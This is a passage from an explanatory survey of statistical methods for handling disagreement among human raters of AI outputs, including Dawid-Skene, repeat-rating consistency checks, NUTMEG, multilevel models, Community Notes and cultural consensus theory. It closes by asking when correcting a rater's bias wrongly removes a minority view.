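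Bonagiri and colleagues changed the goal from correct labels to stable rankings. Their method estimates confusion matrices as Dawid-Skene does but keeps the uncertainty about each label. If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct and a 40% chance of being partly correct, it gets 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 points instead of a full point. To test stability, they remove some raters at random and check whether the ranking of AI models changes. In simulations, plain Dawid-Skene came closest to the true labels. On human judgements from MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, the new method gave the most stable ranking and majority vote the least stable. Where raters mostly agreed, all the methods gave the same ranking.

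Bonagiri and colleagues report that raters were unanimous on only 16.6% of 960 MT-Bench responses, but this figure may overstate disagreement because the study converted comparisons between two responses into labels for each one. A response that beats a weak rival and loses to a strong one then gets conflicting labels even if all 65 raters agree. A stable ranking can reflect an error that all the raters share. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that models like theirs could obscure genuine minority perspectives.

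*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that, for subjective tasks, grouping raters by how much they agree gives better predictions than either majority vote or a separate model for each rater. But a model can predict accurately and still miss a dissenting view. In case 2, with a cutoff of 50, a model that predicts "harmful" for every rater and every conversation gets 27 of 30 labels (90%) right but doesn't capture the disagreement about politics.

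Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Multi-Annotator Tendency Learning*, propose a measure that would reveal this. They calculate how much each pair of raters agrees beyond chance, do the same for the model's predictions of those raters, and measure the distance between the two patterns. A distance of zero is a perfect match, and random predictions score about 0.9. On ratings of how safe city streets look, the models D-LEMA and MaDL were about equally accurate, at 47% and 46%, but MaDL preserved the pattern of agreement better, with a distance of 0.29 compared with 0.36 for D-LEMA. The measure requires each pair of raters compared to have judged enough of the same items, so it can't be used on PRISM.

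## Telling a held view from an unstable answer

The models described so far treat every answer as evidence of something, such as the quality of an item or the rater's severity. But people also answer questions on which they have no opinion. A developer loses little by averaging away a dissenting answer given on a passing impulse, but averaging away an answer the rater would repeat next week overrules a view the rater holds.

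### Answers with no opinion behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many Americans had no real opinion on major political issues and answered survey questions about them more or less at random. People may give such answers, called non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

The main evidence is that people change their answers. In a typical example from Zaller and Feldman (1992), interviewers asked the same people the same questions six months apart. Only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Converse assumed that some people have a fixed opinion and the rest answer at random. If a share s have a fixed opinion, the expected share who give the same answer twice is s + 0.3 × (1 − s). On that assumption, if 50% give the same answer twice, only 29% have a fixed opinion.

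Other researchers attributed inconsistent answers to the questions. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) estimated how much inconsistency vague questions and answer options would produce, and concluded that they explained nearly all the inconsistency in the main earlier study.

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, reject both explanations. They repeated a two-option question within the same survey, after a few similar questions. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer, compared with the 50% that pure guessing would produce. Improving the wording of four older survey questions made no clear difference. They also told people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice for them, and asked them to vote in four contests. The best strategy was to choose A every time, but 45% of people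 did not. Some may have split their votes on purpose, so the experiment may overstate how randomly people choose. It still suggests that people can know which option is better for them and not choose it every time, so a changed answer is weak evidence of a non-attitude.

People can also construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes an experiment with two bets. One offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and the other a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. Of the people who chose the safer bet, 87% then set a higher selling price on the riskier one. Economists who suspected a flaw in the experiment repeated it with better incentives and got similar reversals. A rater might likewise choose one AI answer when comparing two, but give the other a higher score when scoring each.

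### What a second answer reveals

In an earlier example, 73 of 100 raters chose answer A over answer B. The data couldn't show whether all of them leaned weakly towards A or 73 were certain of A and 27 of B. Asking each rater to choose again would distinguish these cases. If every rater chooses A with a probability of 73%, they repeat their choice 0.73² + 0.27² = 61% of the time. If they are all certain, they always repeat it. Two different raters agree about 61% of the time in both cases. The gap between how often raters agree with themselves and how often they agree with one another therefore measures how much of the disagreement comes from held views.

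The same reasoning works for scores. Suppose raters' held views of an answer have variance H, and momentary fluctuations have variance M. The difference between two scores from the same rater then has variance 2M, and the difference between scores from two different raters has variance 2H + 2M. If these differences have standard deviations of 20 and 30 points, M is 200 and H is 250, so held views account for 56% of the variance in scores across raters. Without repeated scores, an analyst would know only that H + M is 450.

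Asking people the same question again shows how often their answers change, but not why. The 23% who changed their answers in Jenke and King's surveys could mean that 46% of people were guessing and the rest always gave the same answer. Or everyone could have had a usual answer and given it 87% of the time. Asking a third time wouldn't help, because in both cases 65.5% of people would give three identical answers. The share giving four identical answers would be 60% in the first case and 57% in the second, so telling them apart takes at least four answers per person and a large sample.

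Retests of preferences between AI answers are rare. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better", so the researchers used only the strong preferences to train and test their reward model. With so few comparisons, the difference between 74% and 59% could be chance. Ignoring ties, people who favoured one answer 71% of the time would repeat their choice in 59% of retests, so discarding the slight preferences may discard real leanings.

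The result depends on how soon a rater is asked again. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that preferences which had shifted while people made a decision returned to their starting point within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. If the question is repeated after two minutes, the rater could still have the same temporary preference, which would look like a held view. If it is repeated after a year, a different answer may mean that the rater has changed their mind for good reasons.

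Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, preferably in different sessions, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. With 20 repeats, a measured agreement of 75% has a margin of error of about 19 points, which is precise enough to distinguish such a rater from someone who guesses between two answers, but not to rank raters by consistency. PRISM participants scored fewer than 50 replies on average, so 20 repeats would have been a large part of their work.

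### Conflicting scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for cases in which the same person had rated similar content twice. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%) were. They conclude that inconsistency is typical of raters rather than confined to a few bad ones.

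However, many of these pairs don't test consistency. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involve identical replies. In the others, raters may have scored the two replies differently because one was better. The same problem probably affects the paper's finding that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. One of the paper's robustness checks counts 43,933 similar pairs instead of 683. Four replies to each of PRISM's 8,011 opening prompts would make about 48,000 pairs, so most of the 43,933 are probably competing replies to the same prompt, which participants were supposed to tell apart.

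The best evidence comes from 44 cases in which one person gave conflicting scores to the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. For example, one person scored a friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 (32%) as constructed preferences. Four looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled view. In a typical case of a constructed preference, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind.

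The classification depends heavily on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight factual cases and none of the other 18. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, so the 57% non-attitude rate is weak evidence about the moral and political questions that are the paper's main concern. The researchers acknowledge that they looked only at conflicting scores, so the rate doesn't apply to PRISM as a whole. PRISM also showed up to four opening replies together, so a greeting may have scored lower when a better one appeared beside it.

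In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice. The 673 observations come from seven pairs of similar prompts, and the researchers considered only three pairs equivalent. Each of the other four pairs, which together supplied 392 observations, had one prompt that raters should have found more harmful. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and the other asks what personal details it keeps about pupils. In 106 observations, raters scored the more harmful prompt over 15 points higher, as expected, but the headline count of 240 inconsistencies includes them. Without them, the count is 134, or 20% of all observations.

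Scores for the equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of observations. In the most striking example, one rater scored two versions of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0. But the average score also fell by 15 points between the two versions, which means many raters responded to the wording in the same direction. The second version mentions maximising power output, which may sound more like an engineering problem. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and some raters may have had a settled reason to disagree.

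### Consistency and strictness

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that less consistent raters are more permissive, using a different measure of consistency. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into harm themes, such as privacy and self-harm. For each rater and theme, they calculated

variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. The researchers interpret a high ratio as a sign of unstable preferences, but the prompts in a theme are all different, so the measure doesn't test whether a rater would give the same prompt the same score twice. A rater with stable preferences can have a high ratio because they judge each request by its details, and will have a low one if they react only to the topic.

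The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Across raters, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes ratings more permissive rather than just adding neutral noise.

Part of this link may come from scores at the top of the scale, since a rater who gives every harmful prompt 100 is perfectly consistent on those prompts. Dividing by the rater's own baseline helps when someone uses a narrow part of the scale for all prompts, but not when their scores cluster at 100 only within the harm themes. Harmless prompts may belong to no theme, in which case they count only in the baseline.

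Suppose one rater scores five prompts outside any theme 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and five within a theme 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The ratio is 0.38. A second rater judges the prompts in the same way but is stricter, and scores each one 30 points higher, up to the scale's limit of 100. The scores within the theme become 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100, and the ratio falls to 0.17. The stricter rater looks more than twice as consistent, but only because the limit compresses their highest scores.

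The equivalent prompts show a similar pattern at the lower end. Two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs averaged 6 points each, and 89% of raters scored them within 15 points of each other. Two questions about computer security averaged nearly 50 points, and only 63% of raters scored them that close together. Ghafouri and colleagues report no test for such effects in their appendices. One test would be to recalculate the correlation using only prompts with average scores near the middle of the scale.

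The paper's abstract also overstates the effect of filtering. It says filtering out inconsistent raters shifts mean ratings by over 13 points, but that is the gap between the consistent and inconsistent halves of the raters. Removing the inconsistent half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

According to the abstract, filtering also reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. To estimate this, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt scored above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The published figure apparently combines both counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. Because the dataset deliberately contains many contentious prompts, some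 verdicts might also change if the researchers removed half of the raters at random.

These results don't show that the filtered verdicts are better. If permissive raters vary more because they judge case by case, filtering removes their view along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting would improve a reward model. Developers also couldn't easily screen raters in advance, because recorded traits such as age, education and politics explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

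*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of what people want robots to do in social situations, gives more weight to participants who make the same choices when they see 20 of its 1,800 scenarios again. Repeating identical scenarios measures stability better than looking at how a rater's answers vary within a theme. But the weighting still favours people with simple rules over people who find the scenarios difficult. Before using such weights, a developer should check whether stable and unstable raters differ in their average judgements, because if they do, the weights also change whose views prevail.

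### Whether a richer noise model is enough

Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the objection that existing models with terms for each rater and item could already account for unstable answers. They agree that these models are available, but argue that different kinds of unstable answers need different treatment. Developers should exclude or downweight non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, and fix the task where it confuses people. The researchers accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. A model with a single noise term could treat this person the same as someone whose choices depend on an irrelevant change of wording.

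They also argue that a standard noise model is badly equipped for the link between inconsistency and permissiveness. This is less convincing, because a hierarchical model can give each rater their own severity and noise level and let the two be correlated. The harder problem is the data. Suppose a score consists of

quality + held deviation + effect of the wording + momentary noise

Repeating an item exactly shows how much a rater's scores vary by chance, and rewording it then shows the effect of the wording. Comparing raters' averages over several repeats and wordings shows their held deviations. With only one score per rater and item, separating the four terms requires assumptions, even in a model that includes them all.

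A rater may deviate consistently because they interpret a word such as "helpful" differently, rather than because they hold different values. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks miss these differences in interpretation. To detect them, they suggest testing whether a question works differently for different groups and interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they reach their judgements.

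*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports ratings that are stable in this way but differ between raters. People rated on a five-point scale how alike two AI answers were, and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the first. But the correlation between raters was only 0.45 for similarity of meaning, compared with 0.69 for similarity of form. The raters may have had different but settled ideas of what counts as the same meaning.

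### Raters who shift together

A shared cause can also make many raters' answers unstable. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that stressful working conditions, such as long exposure to disturbing material, change what raters prefer. Stressed raters might favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation over answers that move on to practical help.

If a fraction f of judgements come from strained raters, and strain raises the probability of choosing a validating answer by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, and a reward model would learn a score difference of 0.12. When β is 10, the formula for how training amplifies score differences implies that this difference multiplies the odds of the validating answer by about 3.3.

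Asking a rater the same question again would reveal such a shift only if the rater's state had changed in between. A rater who sees the same pair twice during one bad week may choose the same answer both times. To detect the shift, a developer would have to compare judgements made before and after distressing work, or by the same people under different conditions. If all raters were always under strain, they would share the error.

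This hypothesis comes with an audit plan, but nobody has yet collected data to test it. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and it is unclear how often people who compare AI answers work under similar conditions. The paper makes five predictions, including that a preference for validation grows with exposure to disturbing content. Testing that prediction requires companies' internal records.

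The planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model, on 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral. It would show whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable, but not whether strained raters caused that style, because GPT-4o, not human raters, supplied the preference ratings for new comparisons used to train the model. To test the cause directly, the paper suggests comparing people's ratings under neutral and stressful conditions. These experiments would need ethical review because they could retraumatise participants.

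## Models that allow groups of raters to differ

Asking a rater the same question again can show that their dissent is stable, but it requires extra judgements. Many datasets already contain other evidence, because raters who share a view depart from the majority on the same items, while careless raters seldom make the same mistakes on the same items. Some models use this pattern to infer a separate answer for each group, called a group-specific label, in place of Dawid-Skene's single true label. In the earlier example, they can infer "gentler" for the eight raters and "blunter" for the two, without treating the two as unreliable.

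A model that allows groups of raters to differ requires information about which raters belong to the same group. Analysts can record the groups in advance, for example by age or gender, or infer them from the raters' answers.

### NUTMEG: one answer per recorded group

NUTMEG changes one assumption of MACE, the model in which a rater either tries or answers from habit. It gives each item i a separate true label T(i, k) for each group k. Rater j, who belongs to group k, reports T(i, k) with probability θ(j) and otherwise answers from a personal habit, regardless of the item. The model therefore treats any difference of opinion within a group as carelessness.

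On a question with two labels, a rater with θ = 0.9 whose habit is to pick each label equally often gives the group's label 95% of the time. If nobody else from the group has judged the item, this rater's label is 95% likely to be the group's answer. A second, similar rater who agrees raises this to 99.7%, and one who disagrees lowers it to 50%.

In NUTMEG's published formula, the groups' labels are independent and each rater belongs to only one group. Fitting NUTMEG is therefore the same as fitting MACE separately to each group's labels, except for an optional step that fills in answers for groups with no labels on an item. The majority's labels don't help to estimate the minority's answers, even if the two groups nearly always agree. Partial pooling across the groups would use that information.

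Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data, in which the true answers are known. They divided 150 raters into a majority of about 80% and a minority of about 20%, and collected five labels for each of 500 items. They varied the share of items on which the groups held opposite views from 0 to 100%, and the average rate of careless answers from 0 to 25%. They compared NUTMEG with majority vote, Dawid-Skene, MACE and two related methods, Learning from Crowds and Bayesian Classifier Combination.

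All five methods recovered the majority's answers well. But because they infer only one label per item, they got more of the minority's answers wrong as the groups disagreed more often. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' answers, but was less accurate for the minority, and its minority accuracy fell by 4% on average when carelessness rose from 0 to 25%.

NUTMEG was also better at estimating each rater's competence, meaning how often they tried. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. But the simulation was ideal for NUTMEG, because the groups were known and each had exactly one answer per item.

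### How many labels a small group needs

With five labels per item and a minority group that makes up 20% of raters, an item gets one minority label on average. About a third of items get none, and another 41% get only one. If the one minority rater gives the wrong label 5% of the time, the groups will seem to disagree on 5% of these items even if they never really do. This may help explain why NUTMEG overestimated how often the groups disagreed when disagreement was rare. It underestimated the rate when disagreement was very common.

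In another simulation, Ivey and colleagues fixed carelessness at 10% and disagreement between the groups at 20%, and varied the size of the minority. With a minority of 30%, five labels per item were enough to get 92% of its answers right, but with a minority of 10%, even 15 would not have been enough. Both designs average 1.5 minority labels per item, so the number of labels from the group matters much more than the total. A developer who wants to know a small group's view can save money by deliberately assigning its members to each item instead of hiring more raters at random.

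The results on real data were mixed. In the POPQUORN dataset, people with recorded demographic traits rated texts for offensiveness and politeness. Ivey and colleagues reduced the five-point ratings to two labels and ran NUTMEG separately for groups based on gender, age, race and education. They then trained a language model with a separate output for each group and compared its predictions with labels from new raters. For politeness, this model matched each group's labels more closely than models trained on majority votes, on MACE's labels or on every individual label did. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly.

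Ivey and colleagues looked at the offensiveness data to find out why. Some raters were offended by an encouraging remark that contained swear words, while others excused an unkind remark that they could read as sarcasm. People of any age or gender can react in these ways, so grouping raters by demographics would not capture the difference.

### When the recorded groups are the wrong ones

The main objection to NUTMEG is that an analyst has to know the relevant groups beforehand, and demographic traits may not reveal them. In PRISM, Raj found only one clear link between a recorded trait and raters' offsets, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. Because offsets reflect how raters use the scale rather than their opinions, this result doesn't rule out demographic differences in what people prefer.

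Even when opinions differ between demographic groups, a model that infers one label per group can miss the division if group membership is only weakly linked to opinion. Suppose 40 of 200 raters hold a dissenting view, including 25 of the 100 women and 15 of the 100 men. Gender then explains 1.6% of the variation in who dissents. Because most women and most men agree with the majority, the model infers the same label for both and treats all 40 dissenters as careless. The analyst might then wrongly conclude that there were no important group differences.

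A multilevel model, another name for a hierarchical model, handles variation within groups better. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, fitted several to safety ratings by 252 people in the United States and India. The raters judged 1,340 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply, with 60 to 104 raters for each conversation. The models describe the tendency to call a conversation unsafe roughly as

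baseline + conversation + rater + group terms

The group terms cover race, gender, age and education, and some models also include combinations such as race and gender. Because each person also has a separate term, two people from the same group can differ without either being careless. However, the models estimate how a group's ratings differ on average, not a separate answer for each conversation.

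Raters' race and gender made little clear difference on their own but mattered in combination. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call conversations unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Race also affected how strongly raters responded to harm. For Indigenous raters, the estimated probability of an "unsafe" rating rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for those they considered extreme. For White raters, it rose by only 11 percentage points. Age mattered too, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction.

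There were only ten Indigenous raters, so some of these estimates are very uncertain. In one of the models, the odds that Indigenous raters with a high school education or less would report a conversation as unsafe were 3.12 times those of White raters, with a 95% interval of 0.79 to 15.71. The prior for the group terms was broad, so it did little to pull such estimates towards zero. An analyst can see from such a wide interval that the group is too small, whereas a single inferred label could look more certain than it is.

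A change in who is recruited can also look like a group effect. South Asian raters' judgements differed especially sharply between the first batch of conversations and the last. Homan and colleagues suggest that raters of colour are more sensitive to unsafe content, which was more common in the last batch. But they had recruited the earlier raters in both India and the United States and the last ones only in the United States, so the difference could partly reflect where the South Asian raters lived.

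The researchers had also excluded 31 raters as unreliable before fitting the models. They flagged raters who disagreed with others unusually often, kept giving the same answer, or worked unusually fast or slowly, and then checked the flagged raters' answers by hand. Frequent disagreement is a risky criterion in a study of group differences, because it can remove members of a small group.

### Community Notes: a division inferred from ratings

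Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, does without recorded groups. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system is meant to display notes that people with opposing views find helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the system's original name, describe the model behind it. It predicts rater u's rating of note n as

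r(u, n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

Here μ is the general level of the ratings, and i(u) is the rater's leniency. The viewpoint factors f(u) and f(n) place the rater and the note on a common scale, and their product is positive when the two are on the same side of zero. The term i(n) is the note's helpfulness after the model has accounted for leniency and viewpoint.

The product works like the tilts described earlier, with f(u) as the rater's tilt and f(n) as the amount of the feature in the note. But nobody has to name the feature, because the fitting procedure finds the values that best explain who liked which notes.

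Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1. All are equally lenient, μ is 0.3, and we ignore the penalty described below. X's threshold for displaying a note was a helpfulness of 0.40 in the original model.

| | Average rating from the 80 | Average rating from the 20 | Overall average | Viewpoint f(n) | Helpfulness i(n) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-sided note | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
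| Note both sides like | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.45 |

The one-sided note has the higher average rating, but only the other note passes the threshold. The larger side can't get a note displayed just by having more members.

This result depends on placing the neutral viewpoint halfway between the two sides, which the ratings alone don't justify. If we add a constant c to every rater's viewpoint and subtract c × f(n) from every note's helpfulness, the predictions stay the same:

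(f(u) + c) × f(n) + (i(n) − c × f(n)) = f(u) × f(n) + i(n)

If the analyst instead treats the average rater as neutral, the two viewpoints become +0.4 and −1.6, and the one-sided note's helpfulness rises to 0.47, which passes the threshold. As with house effects, the analyst has to choose a reference point.

Community Notes fits its model by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty of 0.15 times the squares of μ, i(u) and i(n) and 0.03 times the squares of the viewpoint factors. Because large helpfulness values are penalised more heavily than large viewpoint values, the model explains as much of the ratings as possible by viewpoint first. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that the penalty also acts as partial pooling, since it pulls the estimates for raters and notes with few ratings more strongly towards zero.

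The model finds real political divisions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, fitted it to 133 million ratings without using data on anyone's politics. In the United States, 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had inferred viewpoints on one side of zero, and 95% of those on posts by Democrats were on the other side. The inferred viewpoints matched the main political divide in all 13 countries they examined.

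Wojcik and colleagues compared the model with a simpler rule that selected notes if at least 84% of raters called them helpful. In a survey experiment, people who saw notes chosen by the model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen by the simpler rule. It was 26% in a later survey of notes chosen by the final version of the model.

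### What Community Notes leaves unpublished

Requiring agreement across the divide means that most notes never appear. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, of the notes that called a post misleading, X had displayed 12%, rejected 3% and left 85% undecided. Around the 2024 US presidential election, X displayed 6.9% of notes about the election, compared with 14.7% of all notes from the same weeks. X also displayed election notes at below-average rates around elections in Britain, France and Germany. By contrast, it displayed 39% of notes about scams and impersonation.

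Many undecided notes may be wrong or badly written, so these figures don't show how many good ones X withheld. Ortutay (2024) reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that X showed users no accurate note on 209 of 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared, and this happened more often on political posts.

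A developer could use the same model to score AI answers, with i(n) as the reward. An assistant trained on this reward would learn to give answers that both sides like, but it would get little guidance on questions where no answer appeals to both. The developer would need either several raters for each answer, which PRISM lacks, or a model to predict f(n) and i(n) from the text.

Community Notes gives each rater a single viewpoint number, so it can represent only one main division among raters. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second dimension, but the error on new ratings fell only from 0.076 to 0.073. A second division can still matter to the people on its smaller side, even if modelling it has little effect on the average error. For example, if 2% of raters differ from everybody else on religious questions, modelling their view will hardly improve the average prediction.

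Careless raters can also look neutral to the model. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) points out that new raters start with a viewpoint near zero, so the model treats them as neutral until they have rated enough notes. Someone who clicks at random will stay near zero. To remove such people, the original system fitted the model twice and, between the two rounds, dropped raters who had matched fewer than 66% of the provisional labels. Together with a rule about the notes people had written, this removed about half of the raters. Committed partisans could pass the 66% test by recognising notes that both sides liked. People with a view outside the main divide could fail it because, like careless raters, they matched too few of the labels.

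Judging raters by their agreement with the outcome can also change how they rate. In September 2022, X made permission to write notes depend on how well a person's ratings matched the final results. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved closer to the centre. This fits the paper's explanation that people were hiding dissent to keep their privileges, but the before-and-after comparison can't prove it, especially since X relaxed its definition of helpfulness at about the same time.

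One proposal gives more weight to raters whose ratings the model predicts well, including consistent dissenters. The weight is 1 divided by the variance of a rater's prediction errors. Someone who picks 0 or 1 at random has an error variance of about 0.25, while a dissenter whose ratings are typically 0.2 from the prediction has a variance of 0.04 and gets about six times the weight. In tests on later ratings, the method reduced the average error by 5.7%. But it protects dissenters only when their dissent follows the main divide between raters, because other dissent counts as prediction error. It could also give a high weight to people who mark every note as helpful, since they are very easy to predict.

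### Cultural consensus theory: one answer key or several

NUTMEG and Community Notes assume the number of groups or dimensions in advance. Cultural consensus theory includes a test of whether people share one set of answers. A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder introduced it in 1986 for anthropologists, who might ask villagers which illnesses are contagious without knowing which answers the villagers' culture accepts.

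The theory starts by assuming a single answer key. Person i knows the accepted answer to a question with probability D(i) and otherwise guesses. On yes-or-no questions, two people always agree if both know the answer, and agree half the time if at least one of them guesses. If m(i, j) is the share of questions on which they agree, then

2 × m(i, j) − 1 = D(i) × D(j)

With a single key, the corrected agreement of every pair on the left is therefore the product of two numbers, one for each person. Factor analysis, which breaks a table of agreement down into such products, can check whether this holds. The usual rule of thumb is that there is one key if the first factor is at least three times as large as the second and nobody's estimated knowledge is negative. Two equally large camps with unrelated answers clearly fail this test because they produce two factors of the same size.

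Small groups are harder to detect. Suppose the two dissenters in the earlier example differ from the other eight raters on only 30 of the 100 pairs, with the same rates of error as before. The first factor is still more than three times as large as the second, and all ten raters have positive estimated knowledge, so the test accepts a single key. It does so even though the two dissenters agree with each other on all 100 pairs, when a single key would imply agreement on little more than 60. If they differed from the others on 70 pairs, their estimated knowledge would be negative and the test would reject a single key.

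An analyst looking for small groups should check which pairs of raters agree more than a single answer key predicts. Royce Anders and William Batchelder developed a version of cultural consensus theory that fits several answer keys and estimates which one each rater uses.

### Telling a small group from a few careless people

Two raters who judge the same 100 items and each disagree with the majority on ten would have about one of those disagreements in common if they were careless independently. If they have all ten in common, carelessness is a very unlikely explanation. But the analyst can check this only on items both have judged. If each rater judges 50 items drawn at random from 1,000, two raters have only 2.5 items in common on average.

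Inferring groups of raters takes more data than testing groups that are already recorded, because the analyst has to search through many possible pairs. Suppose 1,000 raters all judge the same ten items, and any two of them agree on each item 61% of the time. A given pair will agree on all ten only 0.7% of the time, but there are 499,500 pairs, so about 3,500 of them will agree on all ten by chance.

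| Approach | Source of the groups | What it needs to tell a small group from careless raters | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NUTMEG | Recorded | Several members of the group judging the same items | A view that cuts across the recorded groups looks like carelessness |
| Multilevel model with group terms | Recorded | Enough members who differ in the same direction, and many ratings from each | Estimates for groups of about ten people are very uncertain |
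| Community Notes | Inferred | Many ratings per rater, and a disagreement that follows the main divide | Other minority views count as error, and random clicking looks neutral |
| Cultural consensus theory | Inferred | Many shared items for each pair of raters | A small group may not produce a large second factor |

Even in a clearly detected group, raters may share a misreading of the instructions rather than a value, so a developer should interview some of them before treating the group's label as a view.

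## When correcting bias removes a minority view

A statistical model can show that some raters hold a stable view that differs from the majority's. Whether a developer should then correct for the difference depends on three premises:

1. The judgements should measure a target, such as which answer is correct or what users prefer.
2. A rater departs from that target in a consistent direction.
3. The departure tells us nothing about the target.

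If all three hold, the developer should remove the departure. They usually hold for polls. The target is the election result, which eventually shows how far off each firm was, and a firm's interviewing method doesn't affect how people vote. With raters, the developer can normally measure only how far someone departs from the other raters. The argument for removal applies only to departures from the target, which can be very different.

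### Five raters with the same record

Suppose ten raters label the same 100 items. Nine of them always agree with each other, and the tenth disagrees with them on 20 items. At least five kinds of people could produce this record.

The tenth rater may habitually pick the first answer when two are close. If the target is which answer is better, the order on the screen doesn't affect it, and all three premises hold. The method of correction still matters, because a position term removes the habit and leaves the rater's opinions alone, while a lower weight on all the rater's votes reduces the influence of both.

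A harsh grader might reject 20 borderline answers that the others accept. If the developer wants to measure quality on a common scale, this is severity, and the developer should correct for it. But a developer who wants to know how many people would accept each answer should keep the grader's stricter threshold, because it is part of what the data should measure.

A pharmacist in a pool of ten raters might notice a wrong dose in each of 20 fluent answers that the other nine prefer. The other nine are then the ones in error, and correcting the pharmacist's labels towards the pool would replace 20 right labels with wrong ones. AtlasIntel's final poll in 2026 was similarly far from the polling average but almost exactly right.

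A speaker of African American English might find 20 posts friendly that the other raters find offensive. The other raters are misreading the posts if the labels are meant to capture what the posts mean to the people who write and receive them, but the dialect speaker's labels are a poor guide if the goal is to capture how the typical rater reacts.

Finally, the tenth rater may belong to a prejudiced bloc and prefer the contemptuous answer in 20 pairs about a minority. That preference is irrelevant if the target is fair treatment, but it counts as much as anyone else's if the target is what the whole population prefers.

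A Dawid-Skene model with a single accuracy for each rater would give all five an accuracy of 80% and a voting weight of 1.39, less than half the weight of a rater who is 95% accurate. Recording the order of the answers would reveal the habit of choosing answers by position, but no measure of agreement can distinguish the pharmacist from the member of the bloc.

| Tenth rater | Target that justifies the correction | Target that rules it out |
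| --- | --- | --- |
| Picks the first answer | Which answer is better | None that a developer is likely to have |
| Grades harshly | Quality on a common scale | How many people accept the answer |
| Spots errors | What a lay reader prefers at first sight | Which answer is correct |
| Speaks the dialect | How the typical rater reacts | What the post means to its writer and readers |
| Belongs to a prejudiced bloc | Whether the answer treats people fairly | What the whole population prefers |

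A developer who wants to keep the dialect speaker's labels and drop the bloc's can't justify that by citing the population's preferences, because the speaker and the bloc both belong to the population. The developer needs a target such as accurate reading or fair treatment, and choosing that target is a moral decision.

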